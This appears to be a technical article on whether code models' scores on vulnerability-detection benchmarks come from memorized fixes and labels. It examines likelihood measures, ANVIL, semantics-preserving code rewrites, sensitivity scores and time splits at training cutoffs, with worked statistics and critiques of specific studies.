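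The fix had lower perplexity than the bug in 62% of pairs when the model had been trained on the fix alone, and in 44% when it had been trained on the bug alone. The figure was 57% for pairs with neither version in the corpus. For a single pair, a lower perplexity for the fix is therefore very weak evidence that the model was trained on it, since this result was only 1.4 times as common after training on the fix alone as after training on the bug alone.

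The minimum token probability, an extreme form of Min-K%, moved in the wrong direction, favouring the fix more often when only the bug was in the corpus. It therefore doesn't measure exposure to the fix in these pairs.

The paper reports that another model, Mellum 4B, did not show the shift in perplexity. This seems to be an error, because perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so both measures must always rank the same version as more probable. By the geometric mean, Mellum's preference for the fix fell from 64% to 47%, much like StarCoder2's.

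The exposure labels can also be wrong. The index stores separate runs of 50 characters, so a match may not include the characters that differ between the two versions. Both versions can then be labeled as present when the corpus has only one. The pairs are also ordinary Java bugs, so the results may not apply to vulnerabilities.

A model can assign a higher probability to correct code than to buggy code for reasons other than memorization. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015) found that simple statistical models gave buggy code a lower probability than other code, and that the difference shrank considerably after programmers fixed the bugs. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) found that most reference solutions had lower perplexity than their buggy versions. Programmers mostly write correct code, so a model can learn what correct code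 usually looks like without having seen a particular fix.

Length can distort the comparison as well. Suppose that a vulnerable function has 100 tokens with an average NLL of 1.0, and that the fix adds a routine check of 10 tokens with an average of 0.3. The average for the patched function is then:

(100 × 1.0 + 10 × 0.3) / 110 = 0.94

By this measure the patched version looks more probable, although the total NLL has risen from 100 to 103. *Mitigating fix reversal* (2026) notes that fixes usually lengthen functions in PrimeVul, so this will happen often. Testers can instead compare probabilities at the first token that differs, where the preceding code is identical in both versions. In `_keyify`, that token is `return` in the vulnerable version and `key` in the patched one. Model A gave `return` a probability of 0.6, which leaves at most 0.4 for `key`, so it favours the vulnerable version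 at that point.

The version of the code that a model rates as more probable can also differ from the version it writes. In the experiment by Al-Kaswan and colleagues, StarCoder2 7B wrote the buggy statement far more often than the fixed one, even when only the fix was in the corpus. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025), models completing bug-prone code wrote the correct and buggy versions about equally often. A tester should therefore choose the measure before looking at the results.

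### ANVIL and vulnerabilities after the cutoff

If buggy code is less probable, improbable lines are a reasonable place to look for flaws. Wang, Liu and colleagues, in *ANVIL* (first posted in 2024 and published in 2026), built a detector on this idea. It hides one line at a time and asks a code model to fill the gap from the code before and after it. Four things go into the line's anomaly score:

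- the average NLL of the original line
- whether the model's line differs from the original
- how the model spreads its probability over the likeliest first tokens
- how complex the original line is

ANVIL needs no vulnerability labels, but exposure to a fix could still help it directly. If the model has memorised the patched `_keyify`, it will fill the gap in the vulnerable version with the call to `escape`. The original line then fails to match and has a high NLL, so ANVIL flags it. ANVIL would appear to have detected a flaw when the model had only reproduced a newer version of the function. Exposure to the vulnerable version would have the opposite effect, because the model would reproduce the flawed line exactly and ANVIL would treat it as normal.

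Wang and colleagues were concerned about the first effect, so they collected 100 CVEs published between 31 December 2023 and 20 April 2024, after the training cutoff of CodeLlama 13B. They compared ANVIL's results on these CVEs with its results on PrimeVul. The ROC-AUC in the table is the AUC defined above, and here it measures how well ANVIL tells vulnerable lines from safe ones.

| Measure | PrimeVul | CVEs after the cutoff |
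|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC | 61.8% | 68.6% |
| Vulnerable line ranked first in its function | 11.7% | 16.4% |
| Vulnerable line among the top five | 41.4% | 47.3% |
| Average rank of the first vulnerable line, divided by function length (lower is better) | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Average length of a vulnerable function | 141 lines | 76 lines |

If ANVIL's performance came mainly from remembered fixes, it should have done clearly worse on the new CVEs, but it did not. The test was also fairly demanding. Many of the vulnerable functions probably existed before the cutoff, so CodeLlama could have been trained on the flawed version without the fix, which would make the flaw harder to detect.

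These results don't rule out a smaller benefit from memory. The new functions are about half as long, which makes it easier to rank the right line near the top. After adjusting for length, the ranking was slightly worse than on PrimeVul. Wang and colleagues also marked the vulnerable lines in the new set by hand, so its labels may be cleaner. Line complexity doesn't depend on the model, and on a third dataset, Magma, it reached a ROC-AUC of 55.6% by itself, compared with at most 60.4% for NLL. Comparing only the NLL part before and after the cutoff would be a more sensitive test for contamination, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

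ANVIL also helped a fuzzer find two previously unknown flaws in SFML, a multimedia library. CodeLlama could hardly have memorized their fixes, but two cases are little evidence of how often the method works.

### When the provider withholds token probabilities

All of these measurements except n-gram accuracy need the model's probabilities for code that the tester supplies. Anyone can get these probabilities by running an open-weight model, but commercial services often don't return all of them.

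| Access | Still possible | Impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Everything above | Nothing |
| Probabilities for generated tokens only | Perplexity of the model's own output; n-gram accuracy | Direct NLL, perplexity or Min-K% of a test function; likelihood comparison within a pair |
| Text only | N-gram accuracy and other completion tests | Every measure based on probabilities |

Some services list the few most likely alternatives for each token they generate. A tester could supply a function one token at a time and look for the true next token in that list. This is slow, and the improbable tokens that matter most to Min-K% will often be missing from the list.

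Even this much access has become less common. *Keep Evaluation Fair* (Zhao et al.) lists OpenAI and Google among the providers that return token probabilities, but users of newer models describe restrictions. On OpenAI's developer forum, the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", and in the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer could get probabilities for the output text only with reasoning switched off. On Google's forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not return probabilities, although Gemini 2.5 Flash had.

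Membership inference is possible from a model's text output alone. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) tests a method based on the overlap between that output and the original text. Such a method has the same limits as completion probes. Chat models are a particular problem because they may not simply continue the code, so Ramos and colleagues excluded them. Even a base model could fail on layout alone in their tests. Llama 3.1 70B put a line break after an opening bracket, and an otherwise correct run of five tokens counted as wrong.

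## Renaming and rewriting the code to see whether the score falls

A tester who sees only a model's verdicts, not its token probabilities, can still look for memorization by changing the test code. The hypothesis is that a memorized answer depends on the exact text the model was trained on, so small changes that preserve the program's behavior should break it. A model that has worked out why the code is vulnerable should still reach the same verdict.

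Here is the vulnerable `_keyify` with its names replaced:

```python
def f1(v1):
    return p1.sub(' ', v1.lower())
```

The renamed function still lets an attacker's script through. If a model flags the original but not this version, it may have been relying on memory. But the old names also gave clues to the function's purpose, and a model that reasoned from those clues could fail in the same way.

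### Changing the code without removing the flaw

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | `int cnt = 0;` | `int v0 = 0;` |
| Reformatting | `if(x>0)y=x;` | The same code with spaces and a line break |
| Reordering branches | `if (a) f(); else g();` | `if (!a) g(); else f();` |
| Swapping operands | `a > b` | `b < a` |
| Rewriting a loop | `for (i = 0; i < n; i++) f(i);` | `i = 0; while (i < n) { f(i); i++; }` |
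| Adding unused code | `f();` | `if (0) { g(); } f();` |
| Refactoring | Two functions repeat the same cleanup lines | Both call a new helper function |

*RustMizan*, the benchmark of Rust flaws mentioned earlier, also deletes all comments first, because those in a patched version sometimes name the CVE.

Any of these changes can go wrong. For example, moving a statement that frees memory can remove the flaw or create a new one. The changed program must therefore compile and pass the project's tests. *RustMizan* reports a trial of 17 kinds of change on four Rust packages, in which 61 of the 68 combinations compiled and passed the tests, and the other seven did not compile.

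To check that the vulnerability is still there, the tester also needs an input that triggers it, since the patched version should pass the tests too. Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, replayed the known crashing input on every changed program. They also fuzzed the original for 48 hours and kept a change only if the new version gave the same outputs on the inputs collected. For `_keyify`, the equivalent of the crashing input would be a link label containing a script, and the script should still run in the vulnerable version but not in the patched one.

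Without an input that triggers the flaw, someone has to read the rewritten code to check that the flaw is still there. For *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025), one of the researchers inspected all 150 transformed programming questions by hand. Labels that give line numbers also need updating, because adding or deleting lines moves the flaw.

### How the ICSE 2026 study measures sensitivity

*Learned or Memorized?* (Djiré, Barr and colleagues, 2026), presented at the software engineering conference ICSE, is the largest test of this kind to include vulnerability data. It tested eight open code models on 19 benchmarks covering code generation, test generation, program repair, code summaries and vulnerability detection. The models were DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B, Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, StarCoder2 15B, CodeLlama 13B, Codestral 22B, OpenCoder 8B, WizardCoder 33B and Magicoder 7B. All are much weaker than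 the frontier models of late 2026.

For tasks that start from code, the researchers replaced variable names with random ones at five levels, renaming more variables each time. They collected three answers per version at a low temperature of 0.3 and averaged the scores. Sensitivity is the largest drop from one level to the next:

sensitivity = max (sₖ − sₖ₊₁), for k = 0 to 4

Here s₀ is the average score on the original code and s₅ the score at the strongest level. (The paper's own formula uses an edit distance, which would rise as answers get worse. Its algorithm uses a performance score, as here.)

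Suppose that three models judge one vulnerable function, and that each score is the share of the three verdicts that are right. These numbers are invented:

| Model | Original | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 |
| B | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

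Models A and B both lose their entire score by level 5, but A loses most of it in one step. Djiré and colleagues expect a sudden drop like this when a model has memorized the answers, and a slow decline or no decline when it understands the code. They repeated the procedure three times and averaged the sensitivities.

One result supports the method. StarCoder2 had a sensitivity of about 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems, far above the other models. According to the paper, its training data included APPS. But that data also included CodeContests, another of the 19 benchmarks, and StarCoder2 did not stand out there. (For these two benchmarks the researchers paraphrased the problem descriptions instead of renaming variables.)

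### What the low score on CVEfixes means

On CVEfixes, every model's sensitivity was below 0.1. On the other five vulnerability datasets (Devign, ReVeal, DiverseVul, VulnPatchPairs and VulDetectBench), it was mostly between 0.4 and 0.8. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models have learned general vulnerability patterns from CVEfixes-style data instead of memorizing particular CVEs. They did not test Big-Vul, PrimeVul or MegaVul, so the result is not direct evidence about those datasets.

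Model C in the example shows one problem with this reading, because it could have understood the function or it could answer "vulnerable" to everything. A model that always gives the same verdict has a sensitivity of zero on both vulnerable and safe code, and such models are common. DeepSeek-R1 7B, for instance, called nearly all of Zibaeirad and Vieira's kernel samples vulnerable. The models in the ICSE study changed their answers on the other five datasets, so they would have to give a constant verdict on CVEfixes in particular, which is possible if its items differ in length, language or layout. Accuracy on each version of the code and the share of "vulnerable" verdicts would show which explanation is right, but the paper reports only sensitivities.

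A model can also recognize memorized code after renaming. Djiré and colleagues concede that a model trained on many copies of a text may learn to tolerate small changes to it, and that this may explain the low sensitivity scores on CVEfixes and Defects4J. *Effective Code Membership Inference for Code Completion Models via Adversarial Prompts* (2025) starts from the opposite hypothesis, treating stable output under small changes as a sign that code was in the training data. If both effects occur, low sensitivity doesn't show whether the code was in the training data.

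The best evidence that memory can survive renaming and rewriting comes from experiments that contaminate a model on purpose. *RustMizan* reports on three small models fine-tuned for ten passes on its own test set. Fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's accuracy in judging whether code was vulnerable from 52.7% to 100%. The researchers then renamed functions and variables, added unused code and inserted comments claiming that the code was safe. After these changes, Qwen2.5-Coder's accuracy stayed at 100%, Qwen3 4B's rose from 94.7% to 95.9%, and only Llama 3.1 8B's fell, from 80.8% to 65.6%. A test that looks for a drop in correct verdicts would have missed the contamination in both Qwen models.

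The same changes did reveal memorization in the Qwen models when they had to name the vulnerable lines. Qwen2.5-Coder's F1 for lines fell from 78.7% to 1.8%. Part of this fall occurs because the changes move lines, which makes memorized line numbers wrong. Ten passes of fine-tuning probably also leave a stronger memory than most pretraining does. Still, the experiment shows that memorized labels can survive these changes much better than memorized locations.

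Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, found something similar with school mathematics problems. They fine-tuned four models on the public wording of 100 problems. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on that wording, compared with problems left out of the training, and by 19 points on paraphrases that were not in the training data. Comparing scores on the original and a paraphrase would therefore reveal only about 6 of the 25 points. They estimate that it would miss 76% of the gain, with an interval from 50% to 113%.

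### Why high sensitivity is ambiguous too

The scores of 0.4 to 0.8 on the other datasets are no easier to interpret. Djiré and colleagues acknowledge that high sensitivity can come from gaps in a model's knowledge. A model that barely understands a function may change its answer for any reason, including chance.

Because sensitivity is the largest of five drops, chance alone can make it high. A model that flipped a coin for each verdict, with three verdicts on each of the six versions, would have an expected sensitivity of about 0.51, although it had neither memorized nor understood anything. Averaging over repeats does not remove this effect, because each repeat selects its largest drop before the averaging. At a temperature of 0.3, real models' verdicts probably vary less than coin flips, but some of the reported sensitivity could still be noise. Running the unchanged function six times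 and calculating the same score would show how much sensitivity arises from noise alone.

Memorization is also unlikely to explain StarCoder2's sensitivity on Devign, because the licence filter should have kept most of that dataset's code out of the model's training data.

Scores can also fall after renaming because names carry information. *When Names Disappear* (2025) reports that removing identifiers made models worse even at predicting what a program does when it runs, which does not depend on the names. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, AI agents had to write inputs that trigger known flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex, succeeded in 63.3% of attempts on the original code and 30.0% after renaming. When the agent knew which artificial change the researchers had made and could rewrite the code first, it recovered 25.9 percentage points on average over such changes. For renaming,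 it could do this by inventing sensible new names, which need not match the originals. The recovery therefore suggests that the score fell more because the code had lost useful information than because the model no longer recognized code it had memorized.

Ordinary refactoring can have the same effect. Zhu and colleagues ran an agent on two neighbouring commits of Mongoose, a networking library, that behave identically and contain the same vulnerability. The later commit moves a few lines into a helper function. The agent found the flaw in the earlier version but followed a false lead in the later one until its budget ran out. Both versions are in the project's public history, so a difference in exposure doesn't obviously explain the result.

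A trained model may also depend on a single variable name. *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) reports that VulMaster, a model trained to repair vulnerabilities, stopped producing a correct safety check after someone renamed the variable `plenbytes` to `nbytes`. VulMaster could have memorized that fix or learned a bad shortcut from several similar ones.

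### Comparing the drop on old and fresh code

A tester can separate some of these causes by making the same changes to fresh code, which the model cannot have memorized. Lost names and awkward rewriting should hurt performance on both sets, but only the old set can also suffer from broken memories:

extra drop = (old original − old changed) − (fresh original − fresh changed)

De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, came close to this design. They applied nine kinds of natural-looking change to Defects4J and to GitBug-Java, whose bugs date from January to October 2023. All seven models they tested fixed fewer of the old bugs after the changes. For three of them, the study also reports results on the newer bugs:

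| Model | Old bugs: original → changed | Newer bugs: original → changed | Extra drop on old bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% → 72.4% | 68.1% → 68.4% | 5.2 points |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% → 61.9% | 50.6% → 52.4% | 5.8 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.2% → 51.4% | 55.3% → 46.7% | −2.9 points |

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the pattern fits memorization of Defects4J, which Djiré and colleagues had doubted because Defects4J showed low sensitivity. But the results on newer bugs come from samples of only 37, 17 and 15. By the dates in the paper, the three models' training data ended in October or November 2023, so the newer bugs are at best less exposed than the older ones.

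Another problem is that De Koning and colleagues counted only bugs that a model had fixed at least once in ten attempts on the original code, which inflates the original score. If a model fixes a bug 10% of the time whatever the names, the bug enters the sample only when at least one of the ten attempts succeeds, and the average success rate in those cases is 15.4%. On the changed version the rate returns to 10%, so the score appears to drop by 5.4 points even though the changes had no effect. This matters most for weak models such as StarCoder2 7B, which went from 13.9% to 6.1%. Choosing the bugs with one set of runs and measuring the original score with another would avoid this bias.

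For four open models, the researchers also compared the drops in score with the probability each model assigned to the original file. The drop was largest for the fifth of the bugs whose files were most probable, as expected if the models had memorized them. For Gemma 2, Mistral and StarCoder2, it grew again among the bugs with the least probable files, which fits the idea that models are also fragile on unfamiliar code.

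No study of vulnerability detection from 2025 or 2026 appears to have made this comparison with fresh code. *RustMizan* comes closest among the detection tests because it uses deliberately contaminated models as a control. Across the four newer models it tested (Qwen 3.6 Plus, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6), neutral changes lowered the F1 for vulnerable lines by an average of 0.5 points, with a 95% interval from a drop of 3.3 to a gain of 2.3. For Claude alone, the interval extends to a drop of almost 10 points. The paper does not report how these changes affected the four models' verdicts, the part of the answer that survived the changes in the contaminated Qwen models.

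Testers who rename or rewrite code should score each vulnerable function and its patched version as a pair, as Ding and colleagues propose. They should also report how often the model answers "vulnerable", because a rewrite can change that rate without making the model worse overall. *LLMxCPG* (2025) reports that rewriting PrimeVul code lowered its detector's precision but raised its recall.

The samples also have to be large. Suppose that a tester has 200 old and 200 fresh pairs, and that the changes alter the result for a fifth of the pairs in each set, in either direction. The 95% interval for the extra drop is then:

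±1.96 × √(0.2/200 + 0.2/200) ≈ ±9 points

An extra drop of 5 points, like those for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, would be well within that range. Narrowing the range to ±4 points would take almost 1,000 pairs in each set. Opoku and Banahene used 40 to 60 private questions as their fresh set and likewise concluded that the fresh set should be at least as large as the old one.

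## Splitting the test set at the model's training cutoff

Code written after a model's training cutoff has so far served as a control, but it can also be the main test. In a time split, the tester compares the model's scores on vulnerabilities that became public before the cutoff with its scores on those that became public after it. If memorized fixes and advisories raised the score on the older items, the score on the newer ones should be lower. The tester needs only the model's verdicts, so the method works on any model. But the dates are harder to establish than they look, and most published splits are too small to reveal a moderate effect.

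The procedure has five steps.

1. Find the training cutoff of the exact model version.
2. Date each item by when its fix and its label became public.
3. Leave a safety gap around the cutoff and drop the items that fall inside it.
4. Run the same prompts and settings on both groups and compare the scores.
5. Report the difference with its uncertainty and the number of items in each group.

### Finding the cutoff

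Model versions sold under the same name can have different cutoffs, so the tester needs the full version name, such as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`. Many studies leave it out. Evertz and colleagues found that 53 of the 72 security papers they reviewed gave too little detail to identify the model precisely.

Training cutoffs differ widely among recent models. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) lists January 2025 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and January 2026 for Qwen3.5-397B. A fix from mid-2025 falls after the first model's cutoff but may be in the second model's training data, so testers can't use one dividing date for both.

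A stated cutoff may cover only pretraining. Developers usually then train the model on conversations, instructions and programming tasks, which can be newer. For CodeLlama, Zibaeirad and Vieira list a cutoff of September 2022, while Szolnoki and Antal (2026), in *JavaVulBench*, list July 2023. Meta made CodeLlama by training an existing model, Llama 2, further on code, so the earlier date may apply only to the first stage. A fix from early 2023 would count as new under the September 2022 cutoff but not under the July 2023 one.

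Splitting at the model's release date is safer than splitting at its training cutoff, because fixed weights can't contain anything that appeared after their release. But this leaves fewer new test items, and it works only if the provider doesn't later change the model under the same name.

### Dating each vulnerability

A tester could date an item by its fix commit, the release of the patched version, the advisory or the CVE record, and these dates can be far apart.

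An item belongs in the new group only if the earliest of these events, usually the fix commit, came after the cutoff. It belongs in the old group only if both the fix and a text identifying the vulnerable version were public before the cutoff. Items that meet neither condition belong in neither group. For a model with a cutoff of 30 November 2017, a tester who dated the Mistune flaw by its CVE record (29 December) would count it as new, although the fix commit (21 November) was already public.

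A CVE's fix is usually committed before the CVE is published. Tran, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *PoCEvolve*, compared these dates for 26,803 CVEs whose records link to a patch on GitHub. In 97.1% of cases, the earliest patch commit came before publication, by a median of 18 days and a mean of 147. So for CVEs published 18 days after a model's training cutoff, we would expect about half the fixes to have been public before the cutoff.

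A commit date may not be the date a fix first became public. Programmers often commit the same fix to several branches, so the tester should look for the earliest copy. A project may also commit a fix privately and publish it later, which makes the recorded date too early. This error is harmless for the new group because it can only exclude an item that would have qualified.

The year in a CVE number is the least reliable date for splitting a test set. It can be the year an organisation reserved the number, which may be before the year of publication. A flaw can also receive a number long after it was fixed. A test set of "2025 CVEs" may therefore include fixes from 2024 or earlier.

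Excluding fixes published within a few months of the cutoff, on either side, protects against the remaining errors. On the older side, the gap also gives forks, blog posts and dataset copies time to appear. A fix published a week before the cutoff counts as old but may have left almost no trace in the training data.

### How many items a split needs

Suppose that a model is right on 72.5% of the older items and would be right on 67.5% of the newer ones. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

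n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies:

n = 7.84 × (0.199 + 0.219) / 0.05² ≈ 1,300

The number falls quickly as the difference grows.

| Difference, centred on 70% accuracy | Items needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 5 points | about 1,300 |
| 10 points | about 330 |
| 15 points | about 140 |
| 20 points | about 80 |

With 200 items in each group, a tester can reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more. Older items are plentiful, and adding more of them helps a little. But even with an unlimited number of older items, the tester would need about 690 newer ones to detect a 5-point difference.

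The formula assumes that the items are independent, but functions from one dataset often are not. If one commit changed twenty functions, a model that has memorized the commit may get all twenty right. The vulnerable and patched versions of a function are also closely related. The tester should count pairs or CVEs instead of functions, and calculate the interval by repeatedly drawing whole CVEs or whole projects at random from the data. The same resampling works for F1, which the formula does not cover.

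### What a drop can mean

A lower score after the cutoff is what contamination would produce, but several other differences between the groups could produce it too.

The mix of vulnerabilities changes over time. In the data that Tran and colleagues collected, JavaScript's share of CVEs rose from below 10% before 2018 to 23.3% in 2026. Suppose a model is right on 80% of cross-site scripting flaws and 60% of memory errors, whatever their age. If the older set is 60% cross-site scripting and the newer set 30%, with memory errors making up the rest, the model's accuracy falls from 72% to 66% even if it memorized none of the fixes. The tester can avoid this by comparing scores within each weakness type and giving each type the same weight in both sets. But this works only for types that occur in both sets, and most of the types in CWE-Trace's older set are missing from its newer one.

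Projects and difficulty also change across the cutoff. The newer items may come from a few active projects or contain longer functions. Label accuracy can differ too, because researchers have had years to correct the older labels. A perfect detector would agree with 92% of the "vulnerable" labels in the best-checked part of PrimeVul but only 60% of those in DiverseVul. If the older items were labeled as accurately as that part of PrimeVul and the newer items only as accurately as DiverseVul, the detector would seem to lose 32 points.

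A second model can help to separate these causes. If model A's cutoff lies between the two groups and model B's lies before both, B cannot have been trained on any of the fixes. Any drop in B's score must come from the items:

extra drop = (A before − A after) − (B before − B after)

If A falls from 75% to 65% and B from 60% to 54%, only 4 points of A's 10-point drop remain unexplained. The comparison is imperfect because B will usually be an older, weaker model, and harder items may affect it differently.

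Evertz and colleagues sensibly advise testers to draw the whole test set from after the model's training cutoff if they can, and otherwise to compare scores from before and after it. A significant drop after the cutoff is usually taken as a warning that leakage may have raised the older scores, but Evertz and colleagues write that it "may indicate the absence of leakage". Testers who followed that sentence as written would clear the models they should suspect. Perhaps Evertz and colleagues meant that the later items had not leaked, but that follows from the dates, whether or not the score falls.

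### Why the absence of a drop does not prove cleanliness

Vulnerable code is often public for years before anyone fixes it. In October 2017, the vulnerable `_keyify` was already public, but its fix did not exist. A model with a cutoff in that month could have been trained on the flawed function many times. The time split would correctly place this flaw in the new group, since neither the fix nor a label was public, but the model's score on it could not be treated as a score on unseen code.

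A time split therefore mainly measures the effect of exposure to fixes and labels. Exposure to the vulnerable code can affect results for CVEs on both sides of the cutoff. It could even exaggerate the drop in scores after the cutoff by making the flawed version look normal to the model, as it can with ANVIL.

Easier new items can hide contamination completely. If memory adds 8 points to the older score and the newer items are 8 points easier, the two scores will be equal. A model that gives nearly the same verdict on everything will also show no drop, as many of the models tested on CWE-Trace did. And "no significant difference" may only mean that the split had too few items to detect one.

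### JavaVulBench and its 200-item sample

Szolnoki and Antal released JavaVulBench in July 2026 with a built-in time split. The dataset has 30,637 Java methods from more than 700 projects and 1,740 CVEs. Of the methods, 5,281 are vulnerable, 4,964 are their patched versions, and the other 20,392 are safe methods from the same file, the same project or elsewhere. The records come from the NVD, GitHub's advisory database and CVEfixes. A filter removes commits that changed only tests or formatting, or only reorganised the code.

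For its time split, the benchmark uses CVEs published before 2023 for training and those published from July 2023 onwards for testing. An audit then divides the 12,139 test methods separately for each model, labelling a method "risky" if its CVE was published by the model's training cutoff and "clean" otherwise.

Szolnoki and Antal report the number of risky methods for only four commercial-service models, listed below. The F1 scores come from a sample of 200 methods, because running every model on the full set would have cost too much.

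| Model | Cutoff used | Risky share of the full test set | F1, whole sample | F1, clean part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 12% | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | June 2024 | 32% | 0.296 | 0.323 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | July 2024 | 44% | 0.302 | 0.286 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | March 2025 | 59% | 0.444 | 0.480 |

For Claude Sonnet 4, more than half of a test set that starts in July 2023 could have been in the training data. The cutoffs for GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-V3 are only a month apart, but that difference moves 1,419 methods, or 12% of the test set, from clean to risky, so a small error in a stated cutoff can change the groups considerably.

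In Szolnoki and Antal's table, three of the four strongest models score higher on the clean part, as do three weaker models: DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. The fourth strong model, DeepSeek-V3, falls from an F1 of 0.302 to 0.286, although Szolnoki and Antal write that all four score higher. CodeLlama 13B stays at 0.331, which is unsurprising, since its listed cutoff of July 2023 leaves almost nothing in its risky part.

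Their explanation is that the risky part contains harder variants of the flaws, not easy ones that a model could have memorized. This is possible, but the sample is too small to support it. If the 200 methods have the same proportions as the full data, about 34 are vulnerable. For GPT-4o, the risky part would contain about 25 methods, only 4 of them vulnerable. Its two F1 scores would fit, for example, these counts:

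| GPT-4o, one possible result | Vulnerable methods found | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | 20 of 34 | 28 | 0.488 |
| Clean part | 19 of 30 | 23 | 0.528 |
| Risky part | 1 of 4 | 5 | 0.200 |

If GPT-4o had found two more of the four vulnerable methods in the risky part, its F1 on the whole sample would have been 0.524, and the gain would have almost disappeared. Claude Sonnet 4's risky part is larger, but its clean part would contain only about 14 vulnerable methods. If the model found one more or one fewer of these, its F1 on the clean part would change by about 0.04, as much as the reported gain.

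The comparison also needs changing, because the whole sample includes the clean part and readers can't see how the models did on the risky part alone. The clean part's F1 could also be higher simply because a larger proportion of its methods are vulnerable. The audit splits the sample by CVE publication date, so some of the fixes it counts as clean were probably public before the cutoff.

Szolnoki and Antal could test their explanation with a model that had seen neither part of the test set. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, whose cutoff they list as February 2023, and ran it on all 12,139 methods. If it also does worse on the methods that are risky for Claude Sonnet 4, those methods are probably harder; otherwise, another explanation is needed. The test would require no new model runs because the published archive includes prediction files.

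### Four smaller comparisons

Four other studies have compared scores on items from before and after a cutoff, each on a different task. A plus sign means the model did better on the newer items.

| Task | Model | Older items | Newer items | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging functions in seven languages | Fine-tuned GPT-4o | 72.0% of 2,026 | 78.7% of at least 314 | +6.8 points (+2 to +12) |
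| Finding the commit that fixed a CVE | GPT-4o-mini | 83.4% of 725 | 88.0% of 25 | +4.6 points (−14 to +13) |
| Triggering Linux kernel flaws | One model, cutoff September 2024 | 58.6% of 58 | 52.4% of 42 | −6.2 points (−26 to +13) |
| Rating a flaw's urgency | GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash | F1 of 0.393 on 192 | F1 of 0.437 on 192 | +0.044 (−0.005 to +0.093) |

The first three intervals follow from the sample sizes, and the last comes from the study. All the named models are old by late-2026 standards.

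The first study, and the only one about detection, is *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities* (Shu, Fu and colleagues, 2025). Shu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on vulnerabilities from 2016 to 2023 and added similar solved examples to each prompt. To check for leakage, they collected 3,138 functions from 2024 and 2025, half of them vulnerable, and prepared them in the same way. They mention a 10% test split, so the test may have used only about 314 of these functions. The model was more accurate on the newer functions than on the old ones, and Shu and colleagues concluded that it does not merely memorize training patterns.

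Their other result points the opposite way, because the model's F1 for naming the vulnerable lines was 0.664 on the old data but only 0.345 on the new. They attribute the low figure to the difficulty of locating lines, but that difficulty existed in the old data too. The pattern resembles the one in *RustMizan*, where rewriting the code hardly affected two contaminated models' verdicts but made their answers about lines much worse. Memory is one possible cause. Another is that fine-tuning and the solved examples helped more on the old data, because its training and test functions came from the same period and often from the same projects.

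The solved examples could also explain why the verdicts stayed accurate. Without them, the fine-tuned model was right on only 54.8% of the newer functions. Shu and colleagues say they split the functions at random within each language. If they did the same with the new data, the patched version of a test function could have appeared as a solved example, and a near-identical function with the opposite label is a strong hint. That hint would be equally available for functions from before and after the cutoff, so a time split would not reveal it.

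The patch-localization study is much smaller but carefully dated. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Vulnerability Patch Localization*, gave GPT-4o-mini a CVE description and a list of commits, and asked which commit had fixed the flaw. They picked the 25 items with CVE numbers from 2024, then confirmed that both the disclosure and the fix commit came after the model's October 2023 cutoff. GPT-4o-mini found the right commit for 22 of them.

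Xu and colleagues also ran Tracer, an older tool that follows links on vulnerability websites and does not use a language model's memory. Tracer succeeded on 16 of the 25 newer items (64.0%) and 472 of all 750 (62.9%), so the newer items were about as hard for it as the full set. That makes a large hidden effect less likely, but with only 25 items the result is still compatible with a drop of 14 points. The task also supplies a description of the flaw, so a model needs to remember less than it would in a detection test.

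*Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tested agents that receive a Linux kernel fix and write a program to trigger the original flaw. The 100 cases come from Google's kernelCTF programme, which rewards people for kernel exploits and publishes many of them, so an agent could have been trained on a working exploit for an older case. The study dated each case by when the patch was submitted, which is a much better choice than the CVE date. It also checked that the older and newer cases were similar. Race conditions, which are hard to trigger, made up 24.1% of the older cases and 23.8% of the newer ones.

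The table shows the result at the model's highest reasoning setting. At the medium setting, success was 48.3% before the cutoff and 45.2% after it. *Patch-to-PoC* concludes that success is not sensitive to the cutoff. However, success was higher before the cutoff at both settings, as contamination would produce, and with only 100 cases the uncertainty in each difference is about 20 points either way. The study rules out a very large benefit from memory but not one of 5 or 10 points.

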